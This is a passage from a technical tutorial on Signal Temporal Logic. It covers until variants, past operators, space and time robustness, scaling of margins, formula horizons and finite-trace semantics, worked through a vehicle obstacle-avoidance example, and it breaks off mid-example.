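The inner interval [0,2] in "reach and stay" starts at the instant set by the outer operator, not at t = 0. On trace A that instant is t = 5, so the interval runs from t = 5 to t = 7. A vehicle that entered the goal region at t = 1 and left after t = 3 would also satisfy the formula. The formula □[5,7](g ≥ 0) instead requires the vehicle to be in the region from t = 5 to t = 7, whatever happened before. Its interval counts from the start of the trace because no other operator encloses it.

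Nested deadlines can therefore add up. ◇[0,4]◇[0,3](g ≥ 0) means the same as ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0), so trace A satisfies it despite missing the four-second deadline. In the same way, the requirement of Maler and Ničković that |x| must settle after a trigger is

□(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → ◇[0,600]□[0,300](|x| < 1))),

where ↑trigger is true at the moment the trigger switches on. The 300 units begin when |x| has dropped below 1, so the quiet period may end as late as 900 units after the trigger.

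This way of counting is sometimes a limitation. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) discusses the requirement that an event b happens within one time unit of the start and that no further b follows within that unit. The obvious attempt in MTL is ◇[0,1](b ∧ □[0,1]¬b). If b happens at times 0.4 and 1.2, the requirement holds, since only one b falls within the first unit. The formula is false, however, because its inner window runs from 0.4 to 1.4 and contains the second b. No MTL formula over sequences of events expresses the requirement, but a logic with a freeze operator can.

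### Variants of until

Published definitions differ on when φ must hold in φ U[a,b] ψ. Here t is the current instant and t′ is the instant at which ψ is true. The Boolean definition of Donzé and Maler requires φ on all of [t, t′], as in the rule above. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a system that translates natural language into STL, excludes t′, so φ may stop holding at the moment ψ becomes true. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does the same. Maler and Ničković exclude both t and t′, as do Fainekos and Pappas. An until is called strict if φ need not hold at t, and matching if φ must hold at t′. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), φ must hold only from the start of the time window.

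On trace A, three formulas are enough to tell all four versions apart:

| φ must hold on | (h ≥ 0.5) U[0,2] (g ≥ 0), at t = 3 | (g < 0) U[0,7] (g ≥ 0), at t = 0 | (h ≥ 0.5) U[5,7] (g ≥ 0), at t = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [t, t′] | F | F | F |
| [t, t′) | F | T | F |
| (t, t′) | T | T | F |
| [t + a, t′] | F | F | T |

For the left formula, h is 0.4 at t = 3, the current instant, so only the strict version accepts the trace. The middle formula means "outside the goal region until inside it", and no trace can satisfy it if both conditions must hold at t′. For the right formula, the clearance drops below 0.5 m at t = 3, and the version that checks only from t = 5 misses this.

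For many requirements the choice makes no difference. In the running example, the goal region and the unsafe zone don't overlap, so a vehicle that has just reached the goal region is outside the unsafe zone. The choice matters when ψ becoming true makes φ false, as in "manual control until automatic control". If a tool excludes t′, writing φ U[a,b] (φ ∧ ψ) includes it. Fainekos and Pappas define the non-strict versions from the strict one, and Bartocci and colleagues note that the strict until is more expressive in continuous time, where it can, for instance, describe the exact moment at which a signal switches.

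A single publication may use more than one version. Bartocci and colleagues include both ends when they introduce until but exclude them in their formal definition of STL. Donzé and Maler include t′ in their Boolean definition but exclude it in their definition of robustness. They state that the sign of the robustness always matches the truth value. But on trace A, the middle formula in the table is false by their Boolean definition and has a robustness of +0.3. Including t′ in both definitions changes the robustness to −0.3 and removes the conflict. The mismatch looks unintentional.

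### Negation normal form and release

Some methods work with formulas in negation normal form, where "not" appears only directly in front of predicates. Duality lets us move a negation inwards past "always", "eventually", "and" and "or". For until, *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) adds a dual operator called release, φ R[a,b] ψ = ¬(¬φ U[a,b] ¬ψ). Release requires ψ to hold throughout the window, but this obligation ends once φ has been true. For example, (g ≥ 0) R[0,7] (h ≥ 0) requires the vehicle to stay out of the unsafe zone for seven seconds or until it reaches the goal region, so a vehicle parked outside the unsafe zone satisfies it.

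LTL can do without release, because an until fails exactly when ψ never comes true or φ fails before ψ has come true. Amara and colleagues used the same rule with time intervals in an earlier paper and now correct it. For example, trace A violates (h ≥ 0.5) U[5,7] (g ≥ 0) because clearance is too low at t = 3. The rule misses this violation because it covers only the window from t = 5 to t = 7, where g ≥ 0 comes true and h stays above 0.5.

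### Past operators

STL also has operators that refer to the past. "Once", O[a,b]φ, means that φ was true at some instant from a to b time units ago. "Historically", H[a,b]φ, means that φ was true at every instant in that range. "Since", φ S[a,b] ψ, is the past counterpart of until. It means that ψ was true at some instant in that range and φ has been true since then. A whole recording satisfies a past formula if the formula is true at the recording's last instant.

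Monitors that run alongside the system tend to use past operators because these can be evaluated without waiting for later samples, and often with very little memory. To track whether h ≥ 0 has held since the start, a monitor stores one true-or-false value and updates it with each sample.

If the future operators in a formula all have time limits, software can convert the formula into one about the past by delaying the verdict. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a library for monitoring STL, call this pastification. In their example, a request signal of at least 3 must lead to a grant signal of at least 3 within five time units:

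(req ≥ 3) → ◇[0,5](gnt ≥ 3) becomes O[5,5](req ≥ 3) → O[0,5](gnt ≥ 3).

The converted formula checks whether there was a request exactly five units ago and, if so, whether a grant has come since. The clearance requirement above converts in the same way, into O[2,2](h < 0.7) → O[0,2](h ≥ 1.5). On trace A this is false at t = 4, so the monitor reports the violation two seconds after the clearance fell to 0.6 m. An earlier report would have required predicting the vehicle's motion, because the clearance might still have recovered in time until t = 4.

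## Robustness: how strongly a trace satisfies a formula

Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals under one requirement: whenever the signal drops to −10 or below, it must rise to 10 or above within two time units. Both signals satisfy the requirement, but the second only barely does, and it violates the requirement after a little random noise is added. Under Boolean semantics, both original signals evaluate to true, which doesn't show that the second is fragile. An engineer who has tested a learned controller in a simulator would want to know this, because on the road the vehicle will encounter sensor noise and worn brakes that the simulator didn't model.

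Robustness replaces the answer "true" or "false" with a real number. Of the several definitions, the one below is still the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). Donzé and Maler call it space robustness because it measures margins in a signal's values rather than in time.

### The rules

Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t on a given trace. Each form of formula has its own rule:

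| Formula | Robustness at time t |
| --- | --- |
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the value of f(x) at t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| □[a,b]φ | the infimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + [a,b] |
| ◇[a,b]φ | the supremum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + [a,b] |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the supremum, over all t′ in t + [a,b], of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), m(t′)), where m(t′) is the infimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) over all t″ in [t, t′] |

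For a list of samples, the infimum is the minimum and the supremum is the maximum. In continuous time, a signal can approach a lowest value without reaching it, and the infimum is then the value it approaches.

Donzé and Maler point out that these rules have the same structure as Boolean semantics. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "not" is a minus sign, "and" is a minimum and "eventually" is a maximum. The only difference is that robustness uses f(x) itself for a predicate, instead of its sign.

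On trace A, the rules give:

- □[0,7](h ≥ 0) has robustness 0.4, the smallest clearance.
- ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) has robustness 0.7, the largest goal margin.
- Their conjunction has robustness 0.4, the smaller of the two.
- ◇[0,4](g ≥ 0) has robustness −0.5, the largest goal margin up to t = 4, and so does the conjunction with this earlier deadline.

On trace B, safety has robustness −0.2 and reaching has 0.3, so the conjunction has −0.2. The until formula (h ≥ 0) U[0,7] (g ≥ 0), which trace B satisfies, has robustness 0.3.

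If "not" appears only directly in front of predicates, a positive robustness value is the largest amount by which one could tighten every predicate at once without making the formula false. Trace A would still satisfy the conjunction if the unsafe zone's radius grew to 1.4 m and the goal region's shrank to 0.6 m.

With nested operators, the result can be less obvious. The previous section's recovery requirement, □[0,5](h < 0.7 → ◇[0,2](h ≥ 1.5)), fails on trace A at t = 2. In numbers:

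| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h < 0.7 | −2.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| ◇[0,2](h ≥ 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| implication | 2.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The implication means "not the first, or the second", so its value is the larger of the first row with its sign flipped and the second row. The whole formula has robustness −0.1 because it would hold with 0.1 m more clearance at t = 2, when the vehicle would not have come close enough to need a recovery within the next two seconds. Satisfying the formula through a recovery would take a larger change, since the clearance at t = 4 is 0.3 m too small to count as one.

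### What the sign and the size guarantee

Two theorems justify reading ρ as a margin. The first is that φ is true at t if ρ(φ, t) is positive and false at t if ρ(φ, t) is negative.

A robustness of zero does not determine whether a trace satisfies a formula. Donzé and Maler's convention of counting zero as true works for a predicate such as h ≥ 0 but not for its negation. When the vehicle is exactly on the edge of the unsafe zone, h = 0, so ¬(h ≥ 0) is false but also has robustness 0.

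The second theorem extends the predicate section's guarantee for h ≥ 0 to formulas with any number of operators. If ρ(φ, t) = r is not zero, shifting every predicate's value by at most δ < |r| at all times leaves the truth value of φ at t unchanged.

The proof establishes something slightly stronger: if every predicate's value changes by at most δ, then the robustness of every formula changes by at most δ. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states this as Lipschitz continuity and proves it by induction on the formula:

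1. For a predicate, the claim is the assumption itself.
2. A minus sign flips a change but does not enlarge it.
3. Suppose a and b each fall by at most δ. Then both are still at least min(a, b) − δ, and so is their new minimum. The same argument works for rises, for maxima, and for infima and suprema over infinitely many values.
4. Until is a combination of minima, infima and a supremum, so step 3 covers it.

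If δ is smaller than |r|, a change of at most δ can't move the robustness from r to zero or past it, so its sign stays the same. By the first theorem, the truth value stays the same too.

Since h and g are distances, moving the vehicle by less than 0.4 m at each sample changes each of them by less than 0.4 m. Every such path therefore satisfies the same conjunction as trace A. Fainekos and Pappas suggest using this in verification. If disturbances can push the vehicle at most 0.3 m away from trace A, a single simulation is enough to verify the requirement for all the disturbed traces.

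However, the 0.3 m has to come from an analysis of the system, because robustness doesn't limit how far the system can stray. Trace B coincides with trace A until t = 5, and two seconds later its clearance is 2.7 m smaller. If the same controller could produce both traces after slightly different camera images, the value of 0.4 on trace A would be correct but would give little assurance about the controller's other traces.

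### The computed value and the true distance

Fainekos and Pappas distinguish the robustness degree of a trace from its robustness estimate. For a satisfying trace, the degree is the distance to the nearest violating trace, where the distance between two traces is the largest distance between their states at any one time. For a violating trace, the degree is minus the distance to the nearest satisfying one. The estimate is the number that the rules compute. If the predicates use signed distances, the estimate is never larger in absolute value than the degree, but it can be smaller.

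The formula x ≥ 0 ∨ x < 0 is an extreme case. No trace can violate it, so its degree is infinite. However, the rules give max(0.4, −0.4) = 0.4 at x = 0.4, and they give 0 at x = 0, a value that does not determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. The rules evaluate the two predicates separately, so they do not account for the fact that together the predicates cover every number.

In a less artificial example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. If the signal is constantly 0, it is 1 away from leaving either interval, so the computed value is 1. But violating the formula requires the signal to be outside both intervals at once, which takes a change of 2. "Or", "eventually" and "until" can cause this gap because a violation has to make every alternative false at once. For a satisfied formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always",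 the computed value equals the change needed to violate the formula.

On trace A, the conjunction contains an "eventually", but 0.4 is still the true distance. Moving the vehicle 0.4 m towards the obstacle at t = 3 puts it at the edge of the unsafe zone, and no smaller move causes a violation.

When the robustness is negative, its absolute value is a lower bound on how much the trace must change to satisfy the formula. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a richer logic that can also quantify over values. Within 10 time units of a trigger, a signal must come within 0.5 of some constant level and stay there for 8 time units. The level is not given in advance, so the robustness is a supremum over all possible levels. In the best window, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, from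 which the signal strays by up to 0.625, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Lowering the peak and raising the lowest points by 0.125 each would repair the trace.

Computing the degree directly would avoid the gap. Fainekos and Pappas describe a way to do this for a finite list of samples, which is to go through every combination of true and false predicates at every sample, keep the combinations that satisfy the formula, and measure the distance to the corresponding set of traces. Two predicates and eight samples already give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and each additional sample multiplies the number by four. In practice, people usually use the computed value instead. A large value proves that small disturbances cannot make the trace violate the formula, but a small value may only reflect how the formula was written.

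### Computing robustness in linear time

The bottom-up procedure for computing truth values also works for robustness, using a row of numbers for every subformula instead of a row of truth values. Bartocci and colleagues show that its running time still grows linearly with the number of samples.

For operators without a time limit, the backward pass from the last sample also carries over. Let φ_k and ψ_k be the robustness of φ and ψ at sample k. For "eventually ψ", the value at k is the larger of ψ_k and the value at k + 1. For φ U ψ, the value u_k is

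u_k = max( min(φ_k, ψ_k), min(φ_k, u_{k+1}) ),

and at the last sample it is just min(φ_k, ψ_k). The first term covers reaching ψ now, and the second covers waiting, during which φ must hold. On trace A:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| g | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
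| (h ≥ 0) U (g ≥ 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The value drops from 0.7 to 0.4 at t = 3, because before that moment the vehicle still has the obstacle to pass.

Evaluating a bounded operator such as ◇[0,2] requires finding the maximum over a window that slides along the trace. Searching each window from scratch is wasteful because, at a hundred samples per second, a two-second window contains about two hundred values. An algorithm by Daniel Lemire keeps a short list of candidates. When a new sample enters the window, the algorithm deletes every older sample that is no larger, since those samples will leave the window sooner and can never be the maximum again. The first entry is always the maximum.

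For ◇[0,2] on the clearances of trace A, the list starts as 3.0, 1.8, 0.6. One step later, 3.0 has left the window and 0.4 has entered, so the list is 1.8, 0.6, 0.4. Then 1.8 leaves and 1.2 enters, which deletes both 0.6 and 0.4. Each sample enters and leaves the list once, so the total work doesn't depend on the width of the window.

"Always" is computed the same way with minima, and a timed until can be rewritten with simpler operators using the identity in the previous section. The total time is therefore proportional to the number of samples times the size of the formula. Donzé and Maler compared their program with TaLiRo, an earlier tool by Fainekos and Pappas, and found that TaLiRo's running time grew exponentially with formula size in at least some cases.

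The survey by Bartocci and colleagues defines the robustness of the predicate x < c as c − x, but the table accompanying its algorithm gives x − c. Implementing the table as printed would give satisfied predicates negative robustness.

### One instant, one predicate, and the choice of units

Minima and maxima return one of their inputs and discard the others. On trace A, the conjunction's robustness of 0.4 is the clearance at t = 3. It would still be 0.4 if the vehicle had passed the obstacle's far side with five metres of clearance, or stopped exactly at the goal's centre.

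*Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Time-Varying Robustness* (2024) replaces the single number with a margin that depends on time. For trace A, the vehicle may deviate by up to 3.0, 1.8, 0.6, 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 0.7 and 2.5 m at the eight samples. The limit is 0.7 m at t = 6 because the vehicle must be in the goal region at some point, and 2.5 m at t = 7 because it only has to avoid the obstacle then. These margins give much more information than the single value 0.4, but they are harder to rank or optimise.

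Selecting a single input causes more trouble when predicates have different units. Suppose the vehicle must also obey a speed limit, and at its fastest it is 0.3 m/s below the limit. The smaller of 0.4 m and 0.3 m/s is 0.3, so the speed margin determines the robustness. If speeds are recorded in km/h instead, that margin becomes 1.08 km/h and the clearance determines the robustness, even though the vehicle drove the same way. Both theorems remain true, but the second now covers an arbitrary combination of deviations, less than 0.4 m and less than 0.4 km/h. Chalupa and colleagues say that such a value has no direct physical interpretation.

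The verdict is unaffected, so this matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a trace passed. It matters a good deal to a program that searches for violations by lowering the robustness. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example is the requirement that a car's speed exceed 20 whenever its engine runs at more than 4000 revolutions per minute:

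□[0,30](rpm > 4000 → speed > 20).

At each instant, the robustness of "rpm < 4000 or speed > 20" is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3000 rpm and a speed of 30, these are 1000 and 10, so the robustness is 1000. A violation needs a low speed as well as a fast engine, but slowing the car down does not change the robustness, so the search cannot detect that progress. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the imbalance sixty times worse. Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two terms by letting the search work on one subformula at a time and learn which choice makes progress. Changing the units had almost no effect on their method.

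The more common response is to normalise by dividing each margin by the range of its quantity. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) illustrates the need for this with a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the robustness is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100, so a nearly inadequate battery scores the same as a full one. After normalisation, the position has a margin of 0.1 and a battery level of 31 has a margin of 0.01, so the battery level determines the robustness.

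Normalising also has drawbacks, because the result is no longer in metres and depends on ranges that somebody has to choose. With a speed range of 2 m/s, the vehicle's speed margin is 0.15. Its clearance margin is 0.1 if the engineer chooses a clearance range of 4 m, but 0.2 if the range is 2 m. The choice of range therefore determines which requirement has the smaller margin and sets the overall robustness.

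Scaling robustness by a poorly chosen range can also mislead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a formula about speed and engine revolutions, with both scaled by a common range from −2700 to 2100. A comfortable speed margin of 45 becomes 45/2100, or about 0.02, which looks like a near-violation. The paper proposes instead taking the range from one part of the formula, selected by that part's robustness on the trace.

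Another option is to squash every predicate's value into the interval from −1 to 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) does this with the hyperbolic tangent, to stop extreme values from dominating a learning algorithm. Signals that mostly stay between −3 and 3 have almost no chance of satisfying either x ≥ 10 or x ≥ 10,000,000, and squashing gives the two predicates almost the same score, as intended. But it also erases differences between large margins, so clearances of 5 m and 50 m both score roughly 1. Squashing doesn't solve the problem of units either. The hyperbolic tangent is an increasing function, so the smaller of two margins stays smaller, and the same predicate still determines the minimum.

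### Margins in time

Space robustness also does not measure how long a predicate holds. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with ◇[a,b](x > 0) and three signals that reach the same maximum within the window and therefore have the same space robustness. The first is positive for much of the window, the second has one short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. A fourth signal, which is the third slightly delayed, violates the formula.

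To tell such signals apart, they define two kinds of time robustness. The left time robustness of a predicate at time t is how far back from t its truth value has been constant, with a plus sign if the predicate is true and a minus sign if it is false. The right time robustness looks forward from t instead. For larger formulas, the same minima and maxima apply as before. With a window from 0 to 7 and illustrative numbers for the four signals, this gives:

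| Signal | x > 0 during | Space robustness | Left time robustness | Right time robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| long stay | 1 to 6 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| spike | 3 to 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| late arrival | 6.9 to 12 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| too late | 7.1 to 12.2 | negative | −∞ | −0.1 |

An event is a moment when a predicate changes its truth value. If the left time robustness is s, moving events later by less than |s| does not change the verdict. The right time robustness gives the same guarantee for moving events earlier. The late arrival could therefore come less than 0.1 later, or much earlier, without changing the verdict. The signal that is too late would have to come at least 0.1 earlier to satisfy the formula. Delaying it further cannot help, so its left time robustness is −∞.

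The value for the spike is low because the guarantee covers delays that affect events separately, as well as delays that shift them together. Delaying the whole spike by 3 would still leave it inside the window, but if its start moves by 0.2 and its end does not move, the spike disappears.

On trace A, the vehicle enters the goal region at t = 4.625 seconds, by linear interpolation between samples. The left time robustness of ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) is 7 − 4.625 = 2.375 seconds, which is how long before the deadline the vehicle arrives. With a deadline of 4 seconds, the right time robustness is −0.625 seconds, because the vehicle would have to arrive 0.625 seconds earlier to meet it.

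Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of margin. For each number c, they count a predicate as true only where f(x) is at least c, and then compute the time robustness. The result is a curve of trade-offs. For reaching the goal on trace A:

| Required depth c inside the goal region (m) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left time robustness (s) | 2.375 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

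A vehicle that ran 1.4 seconds late would still be half a metre inside the goal region by the deadline. Averaged variants of robustness directly reward long stays, and smooth variants replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions. Both come up again in the discussion of training.

Donzé and Maler left open how to design a controller with a large time margin. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem and first distinguishes two kinds of time shift. A synchronous shift moves every predicate by the same amount, while an asynchronous shift can move each predicate by a different amount. Suppose a vehicle crosses a junction two seconds after a pedestrian. If both are equally late, they still miss each other, but if only the pedestrian is late, they may collide.

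The definition of Donzé and Maler is, apart from small corrections, the asynchronous one. For synchronous shifts, Rodionova and colleagues look at the truth value of the whole formula and measure how long it stays constant as t changes. They prove that both measures have the right sign, that zero again decides nothing, and that the synchronous value is never smaller in size than the asynchronous one. It can be considerably larger. In one of their examples, a disjunction stays true for at least four more steps, but its asynchronous robustness is 1, because neither predicate alone accounts for the whole period. (Their names also differ: they call a value "left" if it protects against shifts to the left, which Donzé and Maler call right time robustness.)

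Rodionova and colleagues find a controller's inputs by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Gradient methods fail here because time robustness jumps whenever a predicate changes truth value. The synchronous version takes less computation to solve, so a designer has to decide whether independent delays are likely enough to justify the asynchronous one. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) reduces the extra computation with an encoding that avoids trying every combination of shifts, and reports a speed-up of more than ten times over a naive approach. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) adapts time robustness to paths made of straight segments, with one value per segment instead of one per sample.

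When a robot plans a path around a pedestrian, the pedestrian may arrive early or late, so protection against time shifts in only one direction is not enough. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a margin that covers shifts in both directions at once, and again uses mixed-integer programming to maximise it for systems with linear dynamics.

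## Bounded time: look-ahead, traces that end, and samples

The examples so far have assumed that every trace is long enough for its formula and that eight samples can represent seven seconds of continuous driving. In practice, a monitor on a vehicle has data only up to the present, and the vehicle keeps moving between samples.

A simulation produces a finite recording, which can't refute an unbounded "eventually" or confirm an unbounded "always", so a test of such a requirement can end without a result. If every temporal operator has a time limit, a trajectory of limited length is enough to decide whether any formula holds, as Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) point out in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*.

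Even an infinite recording would not always give the expected answer. Fainekos and Pappas mention the signal e^(−t), which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so "eventually at most 0" is false. A controller that slows down in proportion to the remaining distance has the same problem. If g = −e^(−t), the vehicle is within a millimetre of the goal region after seven seconds but never enters it. The requirement ◇[0,7](g ≥ −0.01), which adds a one-centimetre tolerance and a deadline, is satisfied because the vehicle is within a centimetre of the goal region from about t = 4.6 onwards.

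### How far ahead a formula looks

The horizon H(φ) is how far ahead a trace must extend for the truth of φ to be settled. It depends only on the formula:

| Formula | Horizon |
| --- | --- |
| f(x) ≥ 0 | 0 |
| ¬φ | H(φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ or φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of H(φ₁) and H(φ₂) |
| □[a,b]φ or ◇[a,b]φ | b + H(φ) |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | b + the larger of H(φ₁) and H(φ₂) |

For "reach and stay", ◇[0,5]□[0,2](g ≥ 0), the predicate contributes 0, "always" adds 2 and "eventually" adds 5. The horizon is 7 seconds, exactly the length of the recordings. Fainekos and Pappas work through a larger formula,

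(p₁ U[1,2] p₂ ∨ p₃ U[3,4] p₄) U[4,6] (p₅ U[0,1] p₆).

The three inner untils have horizons of 2, 4 and 1. The outer one adds 6 to the largest of these, which gives 10.

The horizon is a worst case, and a trace can satisfy or violate a formula sooner. Trace A satisfies ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) by t = 5 and violates □[0,7](h ≥ 0.5) at t = 3. The rules can also overestimate the horizon because they use only the shape of the formula. For example, they give ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0 ∨ g < 0) a horizon of 7 seconds, although it is already true at t = 0 whatever the value of g.

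A longer horizon can delay a monitor's verdict and increase the memory it needs. *mstlo* (2026), a tool for monitoring streams of samples, has a delayed mode that waits for the whole horizon before giving a verdict, so it may have to store all the samples in between. For a seven-second formula at 100 samples per second, that is about 700 samples, and the vehicle can travel 14 metres before the verdict arrives. But a monitor can evaluate the same formula again at each new instant, so a seven-second requirement can cover a whole day's driving.

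### When the recording stops too early

Suppose the recording of trace A stops after t = 4. A window from 0 to 7 then refers to three samples that don't exist. The simplest remedy is to ignore them, as Bartocci and colleagues do by restricting every window to the part the trace covers.

This clipping makes "always" weak, meaning that it is true if nothing has violated it yet, and "eventually" strong, meaning that it is false if nothing has fulfilled it yet. On the shortened trace A, □[0,7](h ≥ 0) is true with robustness 0.4, and ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) is false with robustness −0.5, even though the vehicle is half a metre from the goal region and has three seconds left.

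If the drive ended at t = 4, both answers are reasonable. If the simulator crashed, the second answer counts the crash as a controller failure. Trace B can produce the opposite error. If its recording stops after t = 6, clipping gives a pass with robustness 0.3 because the vehicle has avoided the obstacle and reached the goal, but one second later the vehicle is inside the unsafe zone. This error could affect a whole training run if every episode ends on arrival, because □[0,7](h ≥ 0) would then pass each time on about five seconds of evidence.

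This problem is worse for nested formulas. If the recording stops after t = 5, the inner window of "reach and stay" contains only one sample, with g = 0.3. Trace B then passes, because a single sample in the goal region counts as staying there for two seconds.

A window can also lie entirely beyond the end of the trace. If a recording stops after t = 4, □[5,7](g ≥ 0) is true with robustness +∞ because there is no counterexample, while ◇[5,7](g ≥ 0) is false with robustness −∞. Together, these results imply that the vehicle is both always and never in the goal region between t = 5 and t = 7. Fainekos and Pappas describe a variant caused by sampling. If a signal lasts 2.4 seconds but its last sample is at t = 2, the formula □[2.2,4.2]p is true because no sample falls in the window, even though the signal may have violated p between 2.2 and 2.4.

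### Strong, weak and neutral views

How to interpret a finite trace depends on whether it ended or was cut off. In *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues call a path truncated if it is finite but not necessarily maximal, meaning the system might have continued. Such paths come from simulation, hardware resets and bounded model checking, which searches behaviours up to a fixed length. Eisner and colleagues argue that methods for finished traces are not enough for these paths, because a user may also want to require that a test run long enough to meet every outstanding obligation.

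*On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) applies their approach to MTL and distinguishes three views:

- The strong view is pessimistic. It accepts a formula only if the recorded part already confirms it, so it never accepts an unbounded "always".
- The weak view is optimistic. It accepts a formula unless the recorded part already refutes it, so it accepts "eventually, in less than 5 time units" on any trace that has not yet reached time 5.
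- The neutral view treats the end of the recording as the end of the behaviour, as clipping does.

On trace A, recorded up to t = 4, they give:

| Formula | Strong | Neutral | Weak | Three-valued verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| □[0,3](h ≥ 0) | T | T | T | true |
| □[0,7](h ≥ 0) | F | T | T | unknown |
| ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) | F | F | T | unknown |
| ◇[0,4](g ≥ 0) | F | F | F | false |

The strong and weak views disagree only where the recording is shorter than the horizon. The choice between them depends on how the verdict will be used. The strong view suits test sign-off, since an unfinished test is not a pass. A monitor that triggers an emergency stop needs the weak view. Under the strong view, it would stop the vehicle at t = 0 because the vehicle had not yet reached the goal.

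The weak view is useful for "eventually" only if there is a deadline. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) define a weak "eventually φ" as "true weak-until φ". Weak until also accepts traces on which its left side holds throughout, and "true" always holds, so every trace satisfies this formula, whatever φ is. With a deadline, as in ◇[0,4](g ≥ 0), the formula becomes false under the weak view if four seconds pass without g ≥ 0 holding.

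The last column of the table combines the strong and weak views. The verdict is "true" if the formula holds under the strong view, "false" if it fails under the weak view, and "unknown" otherwise. LTL₃, a version of LTL for monitoring, has the same three verdicts. Under its usual definition, the verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of the recording satisfies the formula under ordinary LTL, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) note in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* that earlier work described LTL₃ only in this indirect way, through its relationship to ordinary LTL.

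### Traces that really end

Some behaviours finish, such as a delivery run that ends when the robot docks. LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, can specify these behaviours. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (2018) credits LTLf to De Giacomo and Vardi and presents a more general logic, with a symbol that is true only at the last instant of a finite trace. Requiring this symbol to become true eventually rules out all infinite traces, and negating that requirement rules out all finite ones.

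Treating the last sample as the end changes which formulas are equivalent. On infinite traces, "eventually always φ" is stronger than "always eventually φ", but on a finite trace both mean only that φ holds at the last sample. Their robustness is also the same. Without time limits, ◇□(g ≥ 0) and □◇(g ≥ 0) both have robustness 0.7 on trace A and −1.8 on trace B, which are the final values of g. On trace C, where the vehicle weaves across the edge of the goal region, both formulas are true if the recording stops at t = 7 and false if it stops at t = 6. An engineer who simplifies a formula using rules for infinite traces should therefore check that those rules also hold for finite traces. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives conditions under which equivalences carry over from infinite to finite traces and from finite to infinite ones.

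Despite these problems, the neutral view is cheap to monitor for unbounded formulas. Take the recovery requirement without its two-second limit: whenever the clearance is below 0.7 m, it must eventually be at least 1.5 m. As a formula this is □(h ≥ 0.7 ∨ ◇(h ≥ 1.5)), and a monitor needs to store only one number, r, which it updates with each new clearance h_k:

r_k = max( h_k − 1.5, min(h_k − 0.7, r_{k−1}) ).

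The first term covers a recovery now, which fulfils every outstanding obligation at once. On trace A:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
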